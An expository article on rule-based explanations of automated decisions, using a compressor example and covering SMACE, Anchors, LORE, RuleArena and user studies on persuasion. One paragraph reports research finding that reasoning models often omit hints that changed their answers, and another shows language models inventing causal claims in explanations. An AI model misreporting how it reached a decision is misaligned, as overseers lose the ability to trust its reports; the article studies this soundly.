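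The result is a tested claim about causes, but it contains no rule that the car followed. With a rule engine, an auditor can have both, since the record includes the rule the engine applied and a re-run with vibration at 4.2 mm/s shows whether the reading caused the refusal. The re-run doesn't test whether the bearing caused the vibration. To find that out, somebody has to replace the bearing and measure again.

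### When every step is visible but the reason is not

A report can correctly describe a system's steps without conveying the idea behind them. In *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis*, Sheh and Monteath (2018) give the example of a decision tree that has to learn the boundary y = x. The tree can only compare x or y with fixed numbers, so it breaks the diagonal line into many small if-then rules. Sheh and Monteath consider these rules about as informative to a person as the weights in a neural network.

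Suppose the oil pressure in a compressor's seal must be higher than the gas pressure, or gas will leak out. Both pressures range from 0 to 10 bar. An engineer needs one rule, "oil pressure above gas pressure". A decision tree might divide the gas pressure into ten bands of 1 bar and test the oil pressure against the middle of each band. That takes 20 rules, and if all combinations of pressures are equally common, the tree is still wrong 2.5% of the time.

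With gas at 5.2 bar and oil at 5.8 bar, the report would read "gas between 5 and 6, oil above 5.5, restart allowed". Every part is true, but the reader could not tell that the two pressures matter only in relation to each other. Giving the justification would help, as would letting rules compare one reading with another.

### The case for narratives, and its risk

Cedro and Martens (2026), in *On the Importance and Evaluation of Narrativity in Natural Language AI Explanations*, argue that a list of influential inputs shows what affected a prediction but not why it occurred. Drawing on linguistics and the social sciences, they recommend explanations that read more like stories, with a beginning, middle and end, fluent and varied language, and explicit cause-and-effect mechanisms.

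They measure the cause-and-effect part by counting. The cause-effect ratio is the share of a text that consists of markers from a list of 19, including "as a result", "due to" and "therefore". They then calculate

score = r / (cause-effect ratio)²,

where a lower score is better. The number r describes how quickly a language model gets better at predicting the text as it reads more sentences. Neither part of the formula tests whether a stated cause is real.

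Cedro and Martens compared seven ways of generating explanations on six datasets, including credit and stroke risk. Methods that used a language model generally did better than fixed templates across their seven new measures, but no two methods differed significantly on the cause-effect score. This does not show that the methods were equally good, because a test on six datasets could detect only large differences. The study had no human readers, so it is unknown whether people understand more from explanations with better scores.

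A text can contain many causal words without explaining anything. Cedro and Martens wrote a meaningless paragraph to show that standard language measures are easy to fool. It includes "as a result" and "therefore, the outcome is what it is". With at least two listed markers in 64 words, it has a higher cause-effect ratio than their model narrative.

Their credit example shows a more serious problem. A model rated an applicant a good risk, although the size of the requested loan had counted against them. XAIstories, one of the two methods with the best average ranks, produced a text suggesting that the large amount "may signal confidence in repayment ability". The language model had received the applicant's data and a score for each input's influence, but those scores don't support this idea. Another narrative described the amount as tipping the prediction towards higher risk, the opposite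 of the actual prediction. The texts came from GPT-4.1, a 2025 model. Newer models may make fewer such mistakes, but better writing can also make an unchecked mechanism sound more plausible.

A satisfying explanation can lead people to the right answer without being true. Clancey described medical students who learned that bacteria "eat glucose", which helped them remember that low glucose in the fluid around the brain and spine points to bacterial meningitis. Biologists have since discredited the story, but the rule still works.

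A rule report can still use ordinary sentences and causal words if someone has checked each causal link. "The system refused the restart because vibration was 8.0 mm/s, above the limit of 7.1" describes a step that the evaluation record confirms. Adding "due to a worn bearing" would make a better story and improve its cause-effect ratio, but someone would first have to inspect the bearing.

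## Whether the reported rules produced the decision

An explanation is faithful if it reports what produced the decision. "Restart refused because vibration was 8.0 mm/s" is faithful if the rule engine compared that reading with the limit of 7.1 mm/s and refused the restart as a result. The explanation would still be faithful if the decision was wrong because the sensor was faulty or the limit was too strict.

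One can test a report by changing what it cites and running the decision again. If the report gives vibration as the only obstacle and the compressor stays off at 4.2 mm/s, the report has left something out. How much testing a report needs depends on where its rules come from:

| What makes the decision | Where the reported rules come from |
|---|---|
| A rule engine | The engine's own record |
| A rule that tests the score of a learned model | The engine's record, which covers the rule but not the score |
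| A learned model | Another program, which infers rules from the model's behaviour |
| A language model that has read the rules | The language model's own statement |
| A rule engine that works on a language model's translation | The engine's record, which is only as good as the translation |

### Rule engines that record their own work

If the engine records each result as it computes it, the report comes from the same computation as the decision. But if the record omits the rule's version, a later report may show an old decision beside the current threshold rather than the one the engine applied.

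Other faults make the decision wrong even though the report accurately describes how the engine reached it. A programmer might mistranslate R3 by joining its two detector conditions with "and" instead of "or". With detector A at 25% and detector B at 5%, the engine would evaluate R3 as not met and let the compressor start next to a gas leak. An engineer could find the mistake by comparing the report with the manual, but not by only running the case again, which would give the same answer.

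The engine may also be using last year's rules because nobody loaded the new ones, or a vibration sensor may have come loose and be reading 2 mm/s however much the machine vibrates. A version number in the record is enough to show that the rules are old, but somebody has to inspect the sensor to find out that it is loose.

### A rule on top of a learned score

Many automated decisions combine documented rules with a model trained on past cases to make predictions. A plant might have the rule "inspect the machine if its failure risk is above 0.8", where the risk comes from a model trained on earlier breakdowns. If the model returns 0.86, the rule engine can accurately report that 0.86 is above 0.8, but it can't explain why the risk is so high.

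According to Lopardo (2021), in *Explainable AI for business decision-making*, companies put rules on top of models for conformance, adaptability and transparency. A rule can enforce a strict limit, such as a minimum age for customers, and a company can change its policy by editing a rule without retraining the model.

Lopardo, Garreau and colleagues (2021), in *SMACE*, describe a method that explains both parts together. It scales every input and every model score to run from 0 to 1, then measures the distance d between each value and its threshold in the rule. A condition that is met contributes 1 − d, and one that is not met contributes d − 1, so values near the threshold count most. For each model, a separate method estimates the share of each input in the score. By default this is KernelSHAP, which borrows a formula from game theory for dividing winnings among players. The total for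 input j is

e_j = r_j + Σ_m r_m φ_jm,

where r_j is the contribution of a condition on the input itself, r_m is the contribution of the condition on model m's score, and φ_jm is the input's share in that score.

Suppose the plant inspects a machine if its risk is above 0.8 and it has run for more than 2,000 hours. This machine has a risk of 0.86 and 4,000 hours, on a scale that goes up to 10,000. The condition on risk contributes 1 − 0.06 = 0.94, and the one on hours contributes 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. If vibration has a 60% share in the risk score, running hours 30% and oil temperature 10%, the totals are:

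| Input | From its own condition | From the risk score | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running hours | 0.80 | 0.28 | 1.08 |
| Vibration | none | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| Oil temperature | none | 0.09 | 0.09 |

Ordinary importance scores do badly here because a rule's result changes abruptly at the threshold. In one of the paper's examples, a case misses one condition by 0.1 and another by 0.5. KernelSHAP, applied to the whole system, scores both conditions −0.08, and LIME, which fits a simple linear formula around the case, scores both −0.21. SMACE distinguishes them, scoring the first −0.9 and the second −0.5, although a reader could easily take −0.9 for the wider miss.

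The sign can mislead as well. Lopardo and colleagues write that every input with a negative total has to move if the decision is to change, and their own example contradicts this. The policy there requires that

- x₁ is at most 0.5 and x₂ is at least 0.6,
- a first model's score, x₂ + 2x₃, is at least 1,
- a second model's score, 700x₁ − 500x₂ + 1000x₃, is at most 600.

The case has the values 0.6, 0.1 and 0.4, so its scores are 0.9 and 770 and it fails all four conditions. SMACE assigns the inputs contributions of −1.03, −1.73 and −0.54. But if x₁ changes to 0.5 and x₂ to 0.6 while x₃ stays the same, the scores become 1.4 and 450 and all four conditions hold. The error arises because SMACE uses only the size of each input's effect on a score and ignores the direction.

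The paper also tests the method on 100 rejected cases from each of three datasets, by shifting the inputs with negative totals and checking how often the decision changed. SMACE did better than both other methods on cancer treatment, about as well as KernelSHAP on fraud detection, and not clearly better than either on offers to phone customers. SMACE can't handle a condition that compares two inputs, such as "oil pressure above gas pressure".

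It seems better for such a report to keep facts from the record, such as "Risk 0.86, above 0.8: met", separate from estimates, such as "vibration accounts for about 60% of the score". Adding the two produces a number that is neither a recorded fact nor an estimate.

### Rules inferred from a trained model

If a learned model makes the whole decision, there is no documented rule to report, so some methods look for a rule that matches the model's behaviour around the case. The best known is Anchors (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018). An anchor is a set of conditions that hold for the case and under which the model nearly always makes the same prediction, however the other inputs vary.

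Two numbers describe an anchor A for a model f and a case x. If z is a random variation of the case, then

precision = P(f(z) = f(x), given that z satisfies A)

coverage = P(z satisfies A).

Suppose a model recommends inspecting a compressor that vibrates at 6.4 mm/s and has run for 3,500 hours. A program generates 1,000 variations of this case and runs the model on each:

| Candidate rule | Cases covered | Of these, "inspect" | Precision | Coverage |
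|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vibration above 5 | 300 | 270 | 90% | 30% |
| Vibration above 6 | 200 | 192 | 96% | 20% |
| Vibration above 6 and hours above 3,000 | 80 | 79 | 98.75% | 8% |

With a required precision of 95%, the program rejects the rule with the limit of 5. It prefers "vibration above 6" to the longer rule because the shorter rule covers more cases. Both numbers measure agreement with the model, so the precision would still be 96% if half of the machines that the model flags had nothing wrong with them.

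The real search starts with an empty rule and adds one condition at a time. It estimates the precision of each candidate by generating new variations rather than using a fixed set of 1,000 cases, and it uses most of its queries on the candidates that are hardest to tell apart. It keeps the ten best candidates at each step.

On three datasets and three types of model, the resulting anchors had an average precision of 93.4% to 99.7% on unseen cases. Their average coverage ranged from 1.1% to 28.6%, so some described only a tiny part of the model's behavior. When a case is near the point where the prediction flips, its anchor can include so many conditions that it almost copies the case. For one man whose predicted chance of a high income was 57%, the anchor needed nine conditions. Ribeiro and colleagues thought it unlikely that two anchors with opposite predictions would apply to the same case,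 but Siala and colleagues later found such conflicts in every setting they tried.

*Local Rule-Based Explanations of Black Box Decision Systems* (Guidotti, Pedreschi and colleagues, 2018) introduces LORE, which uses a genetic algorithm to generate artificial cases similar to the real one, aiming for half with the same decision and half with the opposite one. It then trains a small decision tree on these cases. The path that the real case follows through the tree becomes the rule. The paths that lead to the opposite decision and differ from this one in as few conditions as possible become the counterfactuals.

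In one example, a 22-year-old with no job and no car asks for a loan of 10,000, and the model rejects the application. The rule given for the refusal is "age at most 25, no job, amount above 5,000". Under one counterfactual, the applicant would get a loan if they were over 25 and asked for no more than 5,000. Under the other, they would get it if they worked as a clerk and owned a car. Both counterfactuals come from the small tree, and by definition they have to agree only with that tree. The model itself might still reject an applicant who became a clerk and bought a car. A lender should check this by running the model on the changed application before giving anyone the advice.

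Inferred rules describe a model's behaviour but play no part in producing its decisions. Deleting "vibration above 6" would not change what the model does, whereas deleting R2 would change when the compressor may start. This is also why inferred rules can reveal patterns that no institution would write down. One anchor for a model predicting re-arrest included being male and black. Another, for a program that answers questions about pictures, was the single word "What". For one photograph of a dog, the program answered "dog" to nearly any question containing that word, including what floor was in the picture.

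*Rule-Based Explanations for Retrieval-Augmented LLM Systems* extends the idea to language models that receive retrieved documents along with a question. The conditions in these rules are about which documents the model receives. A retention rule states that the answer has a certain property whenever certain documents are included, and an omission rule states that it has a certain property whenever certain documents are left out.

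In the paper's example, a model given three medical documents recommends calcium supplements, an ineffective treatment, for Long COVID. To establish that document 2 always leads to an ineffective recommendation, the program must run the model with document 2 alone, with documents 1 and 2, with documents 2 and 3, and with all three. Unlike an anchor, the rule must hold in every combination. The number of combinations doubles with each added document, but the search can skip many of them because a rule fails as soon as one combination breaks it. If the answer with all the documents lacks the property being tested, no retention rule is possible and the search ends after one run.

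These rules come from actual interventions, so they are good evidence that a document influenced the answer. However, they apply only to that question and that set of documents. If the model's answers vary randomly, a rule may not hold when the same question is asked again. The user also has to define the property, and may need a second language model to judge whether an answer has it.

### Language models that name the rules they applied

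A language model can read a policy, decide a case and list the rules it used, all in one answer. *BOOLXLLM* (Cheng, Kadıoğlu and Wang, 2026) uses GPT-5.2 in this way. The system first learns a rule from bank data to predict which customers will subscribe to a product. It then gives GPT-5.2 the rule and one customer's data, and prompts it for a classification, an explanation and a list called "applied_rules".

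In the printed example, the rule predicts a subscription if the last call took more than 550 seconds, the last contact was at most 100 days ago, or the month is March. The customer's last call took 141 seconds, and the last contact was 6 days ago. The model's explanation attributed the prediction to recent contact, which fits the rule, since the customer meets that condition but not the one on call length. The explanation also included the claim that recent contact signals a customer who is "still engaged or reachable", which is not in the rule.

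Cheng and colleagues argue that basing the explanation on an explicit rule keeps it faithful, but they do not measure whether the listed rules or the classification match a program's evaluation of the rule. The risk of a mismatch is avoidable, because a program can evaluate such a rule instantly and pass the results to the language model, which then only has to put them into words.

It has been easier to measure how accurately models apply written rules. *RuleArena* (Zhou, Hua and colleagues, 2024) contains 95 rules on airline baggage fees, basketball transfers and US income tax, with 816 problems. It separately scores whether a model used the relevant rules, applied them correctly, and reached the right final answer. On the hardest baggage problems, o1-preview, the best model of the time, applied rules correctly 96% of the time when it had a worked example, but only 46% of its final answers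 were right. Small errors add up, and if each step is right 96% of the time and errors are independent, the chance that every step is right falls to 46% after 19 steps.

On basketball problems of medium difficulty, Llama 3.1 70B gave the right answer 36% of the time but used on average 25% of the relevant rules, as identified by GPT-4o from the text of each answer. If every right answer had used all the relevant rules, that average could not have been below 36%. So the model either reached some right answers without using all the relevant rules or used rules that its answers did not show. In either case, a reader could not rely on an answer for a complete list of the rules behind it.

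All these models are now old, and the strongest newer ones do very well on some rules. In *Confidently Wrong* (2026), which tests models on rules with nested exceptions, all the frontier models scored 100% on the UK's English-language rules, while the much cheaper GPT-5-nano scored 48.8%. A plant or office that picks a small model to save money can't assume the large models' results apply. *RuleTrek* (2026) tests 11 frontier models on harder problems, with nine linked rules each on average, and again scores finding the rules separately from drawing conclusions from them.

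The reference answers also need checking. Zhou and colleagues calculated the answers to tax and baggage problems with scripts written from the rules, so an error in a script could cause a model's correct answer to be marked wrong. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (2026) audits and revises benchmarks of this kind.

A model that gets the answer right may still misreport how it got there. Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) by giving models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a note that an expert favoured one option. When the hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning about 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 about 39%. Newer models may do better or worse, but a model's list of the rules it applied could be wrong in the same way. For example, a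 model might refuse a loan because of the applicant's address but cite the rule on income.

The same method would work for rules. An auditor could change the threshold in a cited rule so that the case now passes, leave everything else unchanged, and run the model several times. If the model keeps refusing the case and no other rule requires a refusal, the cited rule did not decide the case.

### Translating text for a checker

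A language model can instead translate the policy or the case into formal conditions and leave the decision to a rule engine or solver. The engine then applies the rules exactly and can record each step. This largely eliminates mistakes in applying the rules, but the model may mistranslate the policy or the case, and the engine will still apply the faulty translation.

Sedigin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, measured the first part of this process, getting rules out of documents. Their system reads company guidelines for people who label data, stores each rule with an identifier and a link to its source, and sends doubtful rules to a human reviewer. It extracted 3,896 rules from 115 documents:

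| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Evidence: rules that closely match a sentence in the source | 84.8% |
| Coverage: source content that the rules capture | 82.6% |
| Hallucination: rules with no similar sentence in the source | 3.2% |
| Hallucination when one model did everything in a single pass | 15.7% |

The remaining 12% of rules fell between a match and a hallucination. Checks and human review clearly help, but the figures measure how similar the wording is, and a rule can be worded much like its source but mean the opposite. For example, "restart if vibration is above 7.1" differs by one word from "restart unless vibration is above 7.1". A language model also scored the rules for clarity and completeness and approved 71.4% of them without human review. In a sample of 300 rules, it disagreed with human experts on 20.

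Sedigin and colleagues use the rules to write instructions for staff, and no engine applies the rules to cases. Before an engine could do so, somebody would have to turn each rule into exact conditions, and the system found gaps, such as missing or ambiguous details, in 26.7% of the rules. Staff can ask a colleague about a gap, but it would have to be filled before an engine could apply the rule.

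How often the law is translated into code also matters. In Dou, Brena and colleagues' *DeonticBench* (2026), a model writes a new program for every case, in the logic language Prolog, from the text of the law and the facts. An older version of its tax problems came with the law already encoded. Writing the rules anew may make the test more realistic, but in a tax office there would be no fixed set of rules before a case arose, and two people with the same income could be assessed under different encodings of the same law. An office that encodes the law once and has experts review it needs to translate only the facts of each new case.

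Amazon sells a checker of this kind, called Automated Reasoning checks, for testing the answers of chatbots against a policy. A language model turns the policy document into logical rules, which the customer can review and correct. When a chatbot answers a question, language models translate the exchange into the terms of those rules and a solver checks it. In the version released in August 2025, Amazon's documentation lists seven verdicts. With the compressor's rules as the policy, they might arise as follows:

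| Verdict | Meaning | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | The answer follows from the rules and the stated facts | "Vibration is 8.0, so you may not restart." |
| Invalid | The answer contradicts them | "Vibration is 8.0, and you may restart." |
| Satisfiable | The answer could be true but does not follow | "Vibration is 4.2, so you may restart." |
| Impossible | The stated facts or the rules contradict each other | "Vibration is 4.2 and also 8.0." |
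| Translation ambiguous | The text has more than one plausible translation | "The pressure is fine." |
| No translations | Nothing in the text relates to the rules | "Thank you for your patience." |
| Too complex | The solver cannot finish within its limits | An answer that involves hundreds of linked conditions |

"Satisfiable" is close to "undecidable", since more facts about the oil and the gas detectors would decide the question. The two verdicts about translation cover visible failures of that step, but a translation can also be wrong without anyone noticing, for example if "the pressure is fine" is translated as a statement about oil pressure when the operator meant gas pressure.

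A verdict of "valid" means that the answer agrees with the rules, but the rules may not have produced it, since the chatbot may have guessed. If the plant acts only on answers that pass the check, the checker controls the outcome, and its record explains why an answer was accepted. If the plant only displays the verdict beside the answer, the language model has made the decision alone.

Tests of the solver alone can make the whole process look more reliable than it is. The formal system in *Confidently Wrong* was given correct rules, so its results reflect how well it evaluates rules, not how well anyone could have translated them. In *OR-License*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested the translation too. They gave 11 frontier models 31 planning problems from paid consulting work, in which the models had to turn a client's documents into a program that finds a good plan. The best model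 met all the client's constraints in 88% of its attempts. Faulty implementation was the largest category of error for only two models. For the others, it was some kind of misreading of the problem, such as a wrong constraint or goal.

The models could question a simulated client at any time, but they asked 87% to 98% of their questions before writing any code. At most 37% of these early questions resolved a concrete problem. For one model, about 71% of questions did so when it had a complete plan that had not yet passed its own checks. A team that translates a policy for a checker could likewise go back to the people who wrote the policy with the first surprising verdicts, when it is easier to see what the rules left unclear.

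## What people learn from rule-based explanations

An explanation can be faithful and still do little for the person who reads it. Experiments on readers have measured at least four effects, which are easy to confuse:

| Effect | What an experimenter can measure | At the compressor |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding | Whether people can name the condition that decided a case, or predict the output for a new one | The operator can predict a refusal at 7.5 mm/s |
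| Persuasion | How often people follow the advice, right or wrong | The operator overrides the system less often |
| Better decisions | How often people's final decisions are right | There are fewer needless stops and unsafe starts |
| Noticing errors | How often people reject wrong advice | The operator doubts a reading of 2 mm/s from a machine that is visibly shaking |

Persuasion can look like an improvement when it isn't one. Suppose a system gives two groups of operators the same 30 yes-or-no recommendations, of which 20 are right, and only one group sees explanations:

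| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice followed | 14 of 20 | 16 of 20 |
| Wrong advice followed | 4 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| All advice followed | 18 of 30 | 22 of 30 |
| Correct decisions | 20 of 30 | 20 of 30 |

The operators with explanations followed four more recommendations, but two of those were wrong. Their decisions were no better overall, and they caught four errors instead of six.

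The result would be different for a more accurate system. If 27 of the 30 recommendations had been right and people had followed the same percentages of right and wrong advice, the explanations would have raised the average number of correct decisions from about 21 to about 23. Persuading people to follow advice is therefore useful if the advice is nearly always right. An experiment that includes only right advice can't show whether people would notice an error.

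### The insulin experiments

The most informative comparison for rule reports used a system that really did follow fixed rules. Van der Waa, Nieuwburg and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating XAI*, asked people without diabetes to imagine that they had type 1 diabetes and needed to inject insulin before meals. An invented system advised them to take a higher or lower dose than usual. Each situation listed three facts, drawn from a set of nine. Six of the nine affected the dose:

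| Fact | Effect on dose | Correct rule | System's rule in the second experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planned alcohol | lower | more than 1 unit | the same |
| Planned exercise | lower | more than 17 minutes | more than 20 minutes |
| Illness | lower | diarrhoea and nausea | the same |
| Sleep | higher | less than 6 hours | the same |
| Temperature | higher | above 26 °C | above 31 °C |
| Expected tension | higher | above 3 on a scale | above 4 |

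The other three (water, caffeine and mood) had no effect.

One group saw rule-based explanations, which gave the deciding fact and the threshold beyond which the advice would have changed. A second group saw two similar past situations, one on each side of the threshold. A third group saw no explanation. The researchers wrote all the explanations by hand and gave only one condition in each, so participants never saw anything like a full evaluation record.

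In the first experiment, 45 participants worked through 18 situations in which the system's advice was always correct, although nobody told them so. They then saw 30 new situations without advice. For each, they predicted what the system would advise and chose the fact they thought would determine that advice.

Another 45 people took part in the second experiment, in which the system used the partly wrong rules. On a day of 28 °C, for example, the correct rule called for a higher dose, but the system's rule did not. In the 18 learning trials, participants found out after each decision whether it was correct. The advice was right in 12 of these trials. Participants then made 30 more decisions with advice that was again right two-thirds of the time, but they no longer found out whether each decision was correct.

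The table below gives the main results. F compares the variation between the groups with the variation within them, and p is the probability of a difference at least this large if the type of explanation had no effect.

| Measure | All three groups | Rules compared with no explanation | Examples compared with no explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming the decisive fact | F(2, 42) = 14.816, p < 0.001 | better, p < 0.001 | no clear difference, p = 0.796 |
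| Predicting the advice | p = 0.264 | no clear difference | no clear difference |
| Self-rated understanding | F(2, 41) = 7.222, p = 0.002 | higher, p = 0.001 | no clear difference, p = 0.283 |
| Following the advice | F(2, 41) = 11.593, p < 0.001 | more often, p = 0.049 | more often, p < 0.001 |
| Making correct decisions | F(2, 41) = 1.716, p = 0.192 | no clear difference | no clear difference |

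(The paper also prints F = 14.816 for predicting the advice, apparently by mistake, since p = 0.264 would require an F of about 1.4.)

Rules helped people identify the decisive fact. The type of explanation accounted for about 41% of the variation in how often participants named it. This is the clearest benefit of rule-based explanations in either experiment. It is useful because an operator who knows that detector B decided the case knows where to look.

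It is less clear why this didn't help people predict the advice. Someone may remember that temperature mattered but forget the threshold, or whether heat raises or lowers the dose. The task may also have been too easy to show a benefit. Even without explanations, people named the decisive fact nearly 70% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from guessing. With about 15 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect.

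Participants' ratings of their own understanding were a poor guide to what they had learned. Those who saw rules rated their understanding higher than those who saw no explanation, but across all participants these ratings had almost no correlation with correct predictions (r = −0.007) and only a weak one with naming the decisive fact (r = 0.192, p = 0.211). A company that tested its rule reports by asking users whether they understood the system could get high ratings even if users could not predict what it would do.

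Participants were also poor judges of the system's accuracy. On average, they estimated it at about 75% in both experiments, although the advice was always right in the first and only two-thirds of the time in the second. The error in the first experiment is understandable, since participants received no feedback.

The persuasive effect of the rules is less certain than that of the examples. The researchers excluded one person in the rule group who had followed only a third of the advice, and report that this affected the result. Even after the exclusion, p was 0.049, so the finding for rules could easily be due to chance. Van der Waa and colleagues conclude that both kinds of explanation led people to follow advice more often, even when it was wrong. Their measure counts right and wrong advice together, so it does not show how much of the increase was in wrong advice. But people followed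 more advice without clearly making more correct decisions, which is what one would expect if they followed more of both.

Anyone who knew that the correct threshold was 26 °C could have used the rule explanations to reject advice based on a threshold of 31 °C. But three of the system's thresholds were wrong, and the participants had to work out the correct ones from only six errors, an average of two per threshold. An engineer who could look them up in the plant's manual would have a much easier task. The experiment therefore shows only that these participants didn't clearly benefit from the explanations when they had to discover the correct thresholds themselves. Rule reports may still help people who already know the correct thresholds to find wrong ones.

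### "Why", "why not" and the reasons for a rule

The insulin explanations covered both why the system gave its advice and what would have led to different advice. Lim, Dey and Avrahami (2009) had studied these separately in *Why and Why Not Explanations Improve the Intelligibility of Context-Aware Intelligent Systems*. According to van der Waa and colleagues' summary of that work, rules helped people understand a system's behaviour, especially when the rules explained why it had done something rather than why it had not done what people expected.

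One possible reason is that "why not" answers are often longer. The compressor stays off if any one of several things is wrong, so "R2 blocked it" can fully explain why it stayed off. Explaining why it didn't start may mean covering every requirement that failed. "Why not" answers are still worth including because an operator needs them to get the machine running, but they may need more careful wording.

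Several participants in the insulin experiments wanted to know the reasons behind the rules, and most of those who had seen explanations found it hard to apply them to new situations. They had learned that the system used a threshold without learning why. Van der Waa and colleagues suspect this is the main reason the explanations didn't help people predict the advice, but neither experiment gave any group the reasons, so the idea is untested.

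Earlier research on expert systems did test the effect of giving reasons. Ye and Johnson (1995), in *The Impact of Explanation Facilities on User Acceptance of Expert Systems Advice*, showed 20 practising auditors the conclusions of a simulated auditing system. They tested three types of explanation: a trace of the steps, a justification and an account of the system's strategy. Explanations made the advice more acceptable, and justifications changed the auditors' attitudes most.

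The auditors were professionals judging advice in their own field, which is rare in this research. But the study measured whether they accepted the advice, and Ye and Johnson expect the results to apply to fields like auditing, where conclusions are hard to check. In such fields, an explanation that makes people accept good advice may also make them accept bad advice, and the mistake would be hard to detect.

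Everett (1994), in *An empirical investigation of the effect of variations in expert system explanation*, found a similar difference between traces and justifications in an experiment with 260 students, who matched products to manufacturing processes. Traces helped the students reproduce the system's reasoning, while justifications led them to agree with its conclusions. The presence of a justification also affected how easy they found the system to use, although it had no bearing on actual ease of use. A justification can evidently improve people's opinion of the whole system, including parts unrelated to it.

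In a rule report, the trace and the justification therefore seem to serve different purposes. The rows of the compressor table let a reader repeat the check. Explaining that heavy vibration can crack a shaft would probably make the operator more willing to accept the refusal, but it would do so just as much if the sensor were faulty. Giving the reading before the reason might encourage people to check before they agree, though neither study tested this.

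### Six forms of help with a loan decision

Cau and Spano (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions*, compared rule-based explanations with more alternatives and more people. They divided 288 participants equally among six conditions:

- no AI
- the AI's prediction, with its confidence and general accuracy
- the same information with similar past applications
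- the same information with feature-importance scores
- the same information with a rule
- the same information with counterfactuals

Participants practised on eight loan applications, deciding whether to accept or reject each one and learning the right answer after each decision. They then judged eight more without feedback, earning a £0.12 bonus for each correct decision.

Anchors inferred the rules from a trained model that combined 100 decision trees. The study can therefore show how people respond to the format of a rule, but not how they respond to a documented rule that determined the decision.

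The display may also have been easy to misread. It showed each rule's precision, which Cau and Spano required to be at least 95%. Precision measures agreement with the model, but a participant could reasonably have taken it as the chance that the advice was right, which was only 62.5% across the eight main cases.

No form of help significantly improved accuracy. Cau and Spano required p < 0.01 because they were testing several hypotheses. Counterfactuals came closest (p = 0.0149), followed by feature-importance scores (p = 0.0349). Rules showed no tendency to improve accuracy. Participants found counterfactuals harder to understand than feature-importance scores, so again the explanations people found clearest were not the ones that came closest to improving their accuracy.

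Twelve participants called the rules useful and easy to understand, while another twelve found them hard to understand and felt the reasoning behind them was missing. One participant complained that the choices were harder because some rules contained more information than others.

The AI's stated confidence had a much clearer effect than any explanation. High confidence multiplied the odds that people would agree with the AI by about 3.4. The eight cases show what this meant in practice:

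| AI advice | Stated confidence | Participants who followed it, for each case |
|---|---|---|
| Right | high | 90.4%, 85.4% |
| Right | low | 71.2%, 56.2%, 44.2% |
| Wrong | high | 85.4%, 72.9% |
| Wrong | low | 72.1% |

On average, participants followed wrong advice 77% of the time and right advice 69% of the time. They made the correct decision in 52% of cases, but could have reached 62.5% by always copying the AI. These averages cover only eight cases and combine participants who saw different kinds of explanation, so they don't show whether the rule group did better or worse than the others. They do show that participants, most of whom had no experience with the task, rarely noticed the AI's errors.

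Cau and Spano deliberately included more errors than the model usually makes. Participants saw an accuracy of 83% on the screen, which was correct for the model's test data but too high for these cases. A plant could create the same problem by showing a system's long-run accuracy beside every recommendation, even in unusual cases where the system is much less reliable.

### Do explanations help people reject wrong advice?

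Several other recent experiments have measured this directly, but with explanations in ordinary language or charts rather than rules. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), participants overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.515). Explanations still improved the overall score for appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. An overall score can rise because people follow more of the right advice, even if they catch no more errors, as in the invented example with 27 right recommendations.

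The same experiment compared a single piece of AI advice with advice broken down by type of data. The breakdown also improved the overall score, but people overrode wrong advice less often when they saw the breakdown. A table that splits a decision into its conditions could have a similar effect if readers take detail as a sign of quality. This experiment doesn't show whether that happens with rules, but it would be worth testing before assuming that more detail helps people find errors.

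*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) found no significant difference in overreliance between people who saw explanations and people who did not (p = 0.307), although those who saw explanations rated the system's output as more helpful. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), people made a choice, saw the AI's suggestion, and could then switch. Among participants without AI experience who saw text explanations, 76.7% switched from a wrong choice when the AI was right, and almost as many (73.3%) switched from a right choice when the AI was wrong.

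Explanations can also make people more confident without making them more accurate. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants answered difficult questions in three stages:

| Stage | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Alone | 37.0% |
| After seeing the AI's answer | 49.8% |
| After also seeing an explanation | 48.8% |

Accuracy did not change significantly between the last two stages (p = 0.960), but confidence rose (p = 0.010). Comparing only the first and last stages would have made a gain that came from the AI's answer look like an effect of the explanation. For the same reason, a plant that introduces a rule engine and its reports on the same day can't attribute any improvement to the reports.

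Documented rules might work better than these explanations, because a reader can check a reported reading against a gauge and a threshold against a manual. With free text, there may be nothing to check. In the insulin experiment, there was no clear improvement when people were given a threshold, but they had no manual. It is still unknown whether people catch more errors when they have both the report and something to check it against.

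### How many conditions to show

*A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) describes a study of 100 people by Narayanan and colleagues. Participants took longer to respond and were less satisfied when explanations were longer, repeated the same variables, or contained more "cognitive chunks", meaning separate ideas that the reader has to keep in mind. "Lubrication ready" in the compressor table is probably such an idea. Using it in R4 avoids repeating the conditions on pressure and temperature, but the reader has to look up R1 to find out what it means.

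Too little detail can also cause problems. Van der Waa and colleagues cite a study of medical advice by Bussone, Stumpf and O'Sullivan (2015), in which people relied too much on the system when explanations included too many factors, and too much on themselves when explanations included too few. These findings don't establish a number of conditions that would suit every report, but they support putting the decisive conditions first and keeping the full record available for anyone who wants to check it.

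The full record should be easy to open. Everett compared explanations that appeared automatically with explanations users had to request, and the differences indicate that even a single keystroke may affect whether people look at them. If a safety-critical row, such as the one for a silent gas detector, appears only after a click, some operators will probably never see it.

### Experiments that are still missing

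Most participants in these studies were laypeople doing an unfamiliar task for a short time. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), for example, 320 people recruited online each completed 6 practice trials and 20 test trials, and most finished within 20 minutes. The loan experiment took 18 minutes on average. A technician who works with the same four rules for years has much more time to learn them, but may stop reading the reports.

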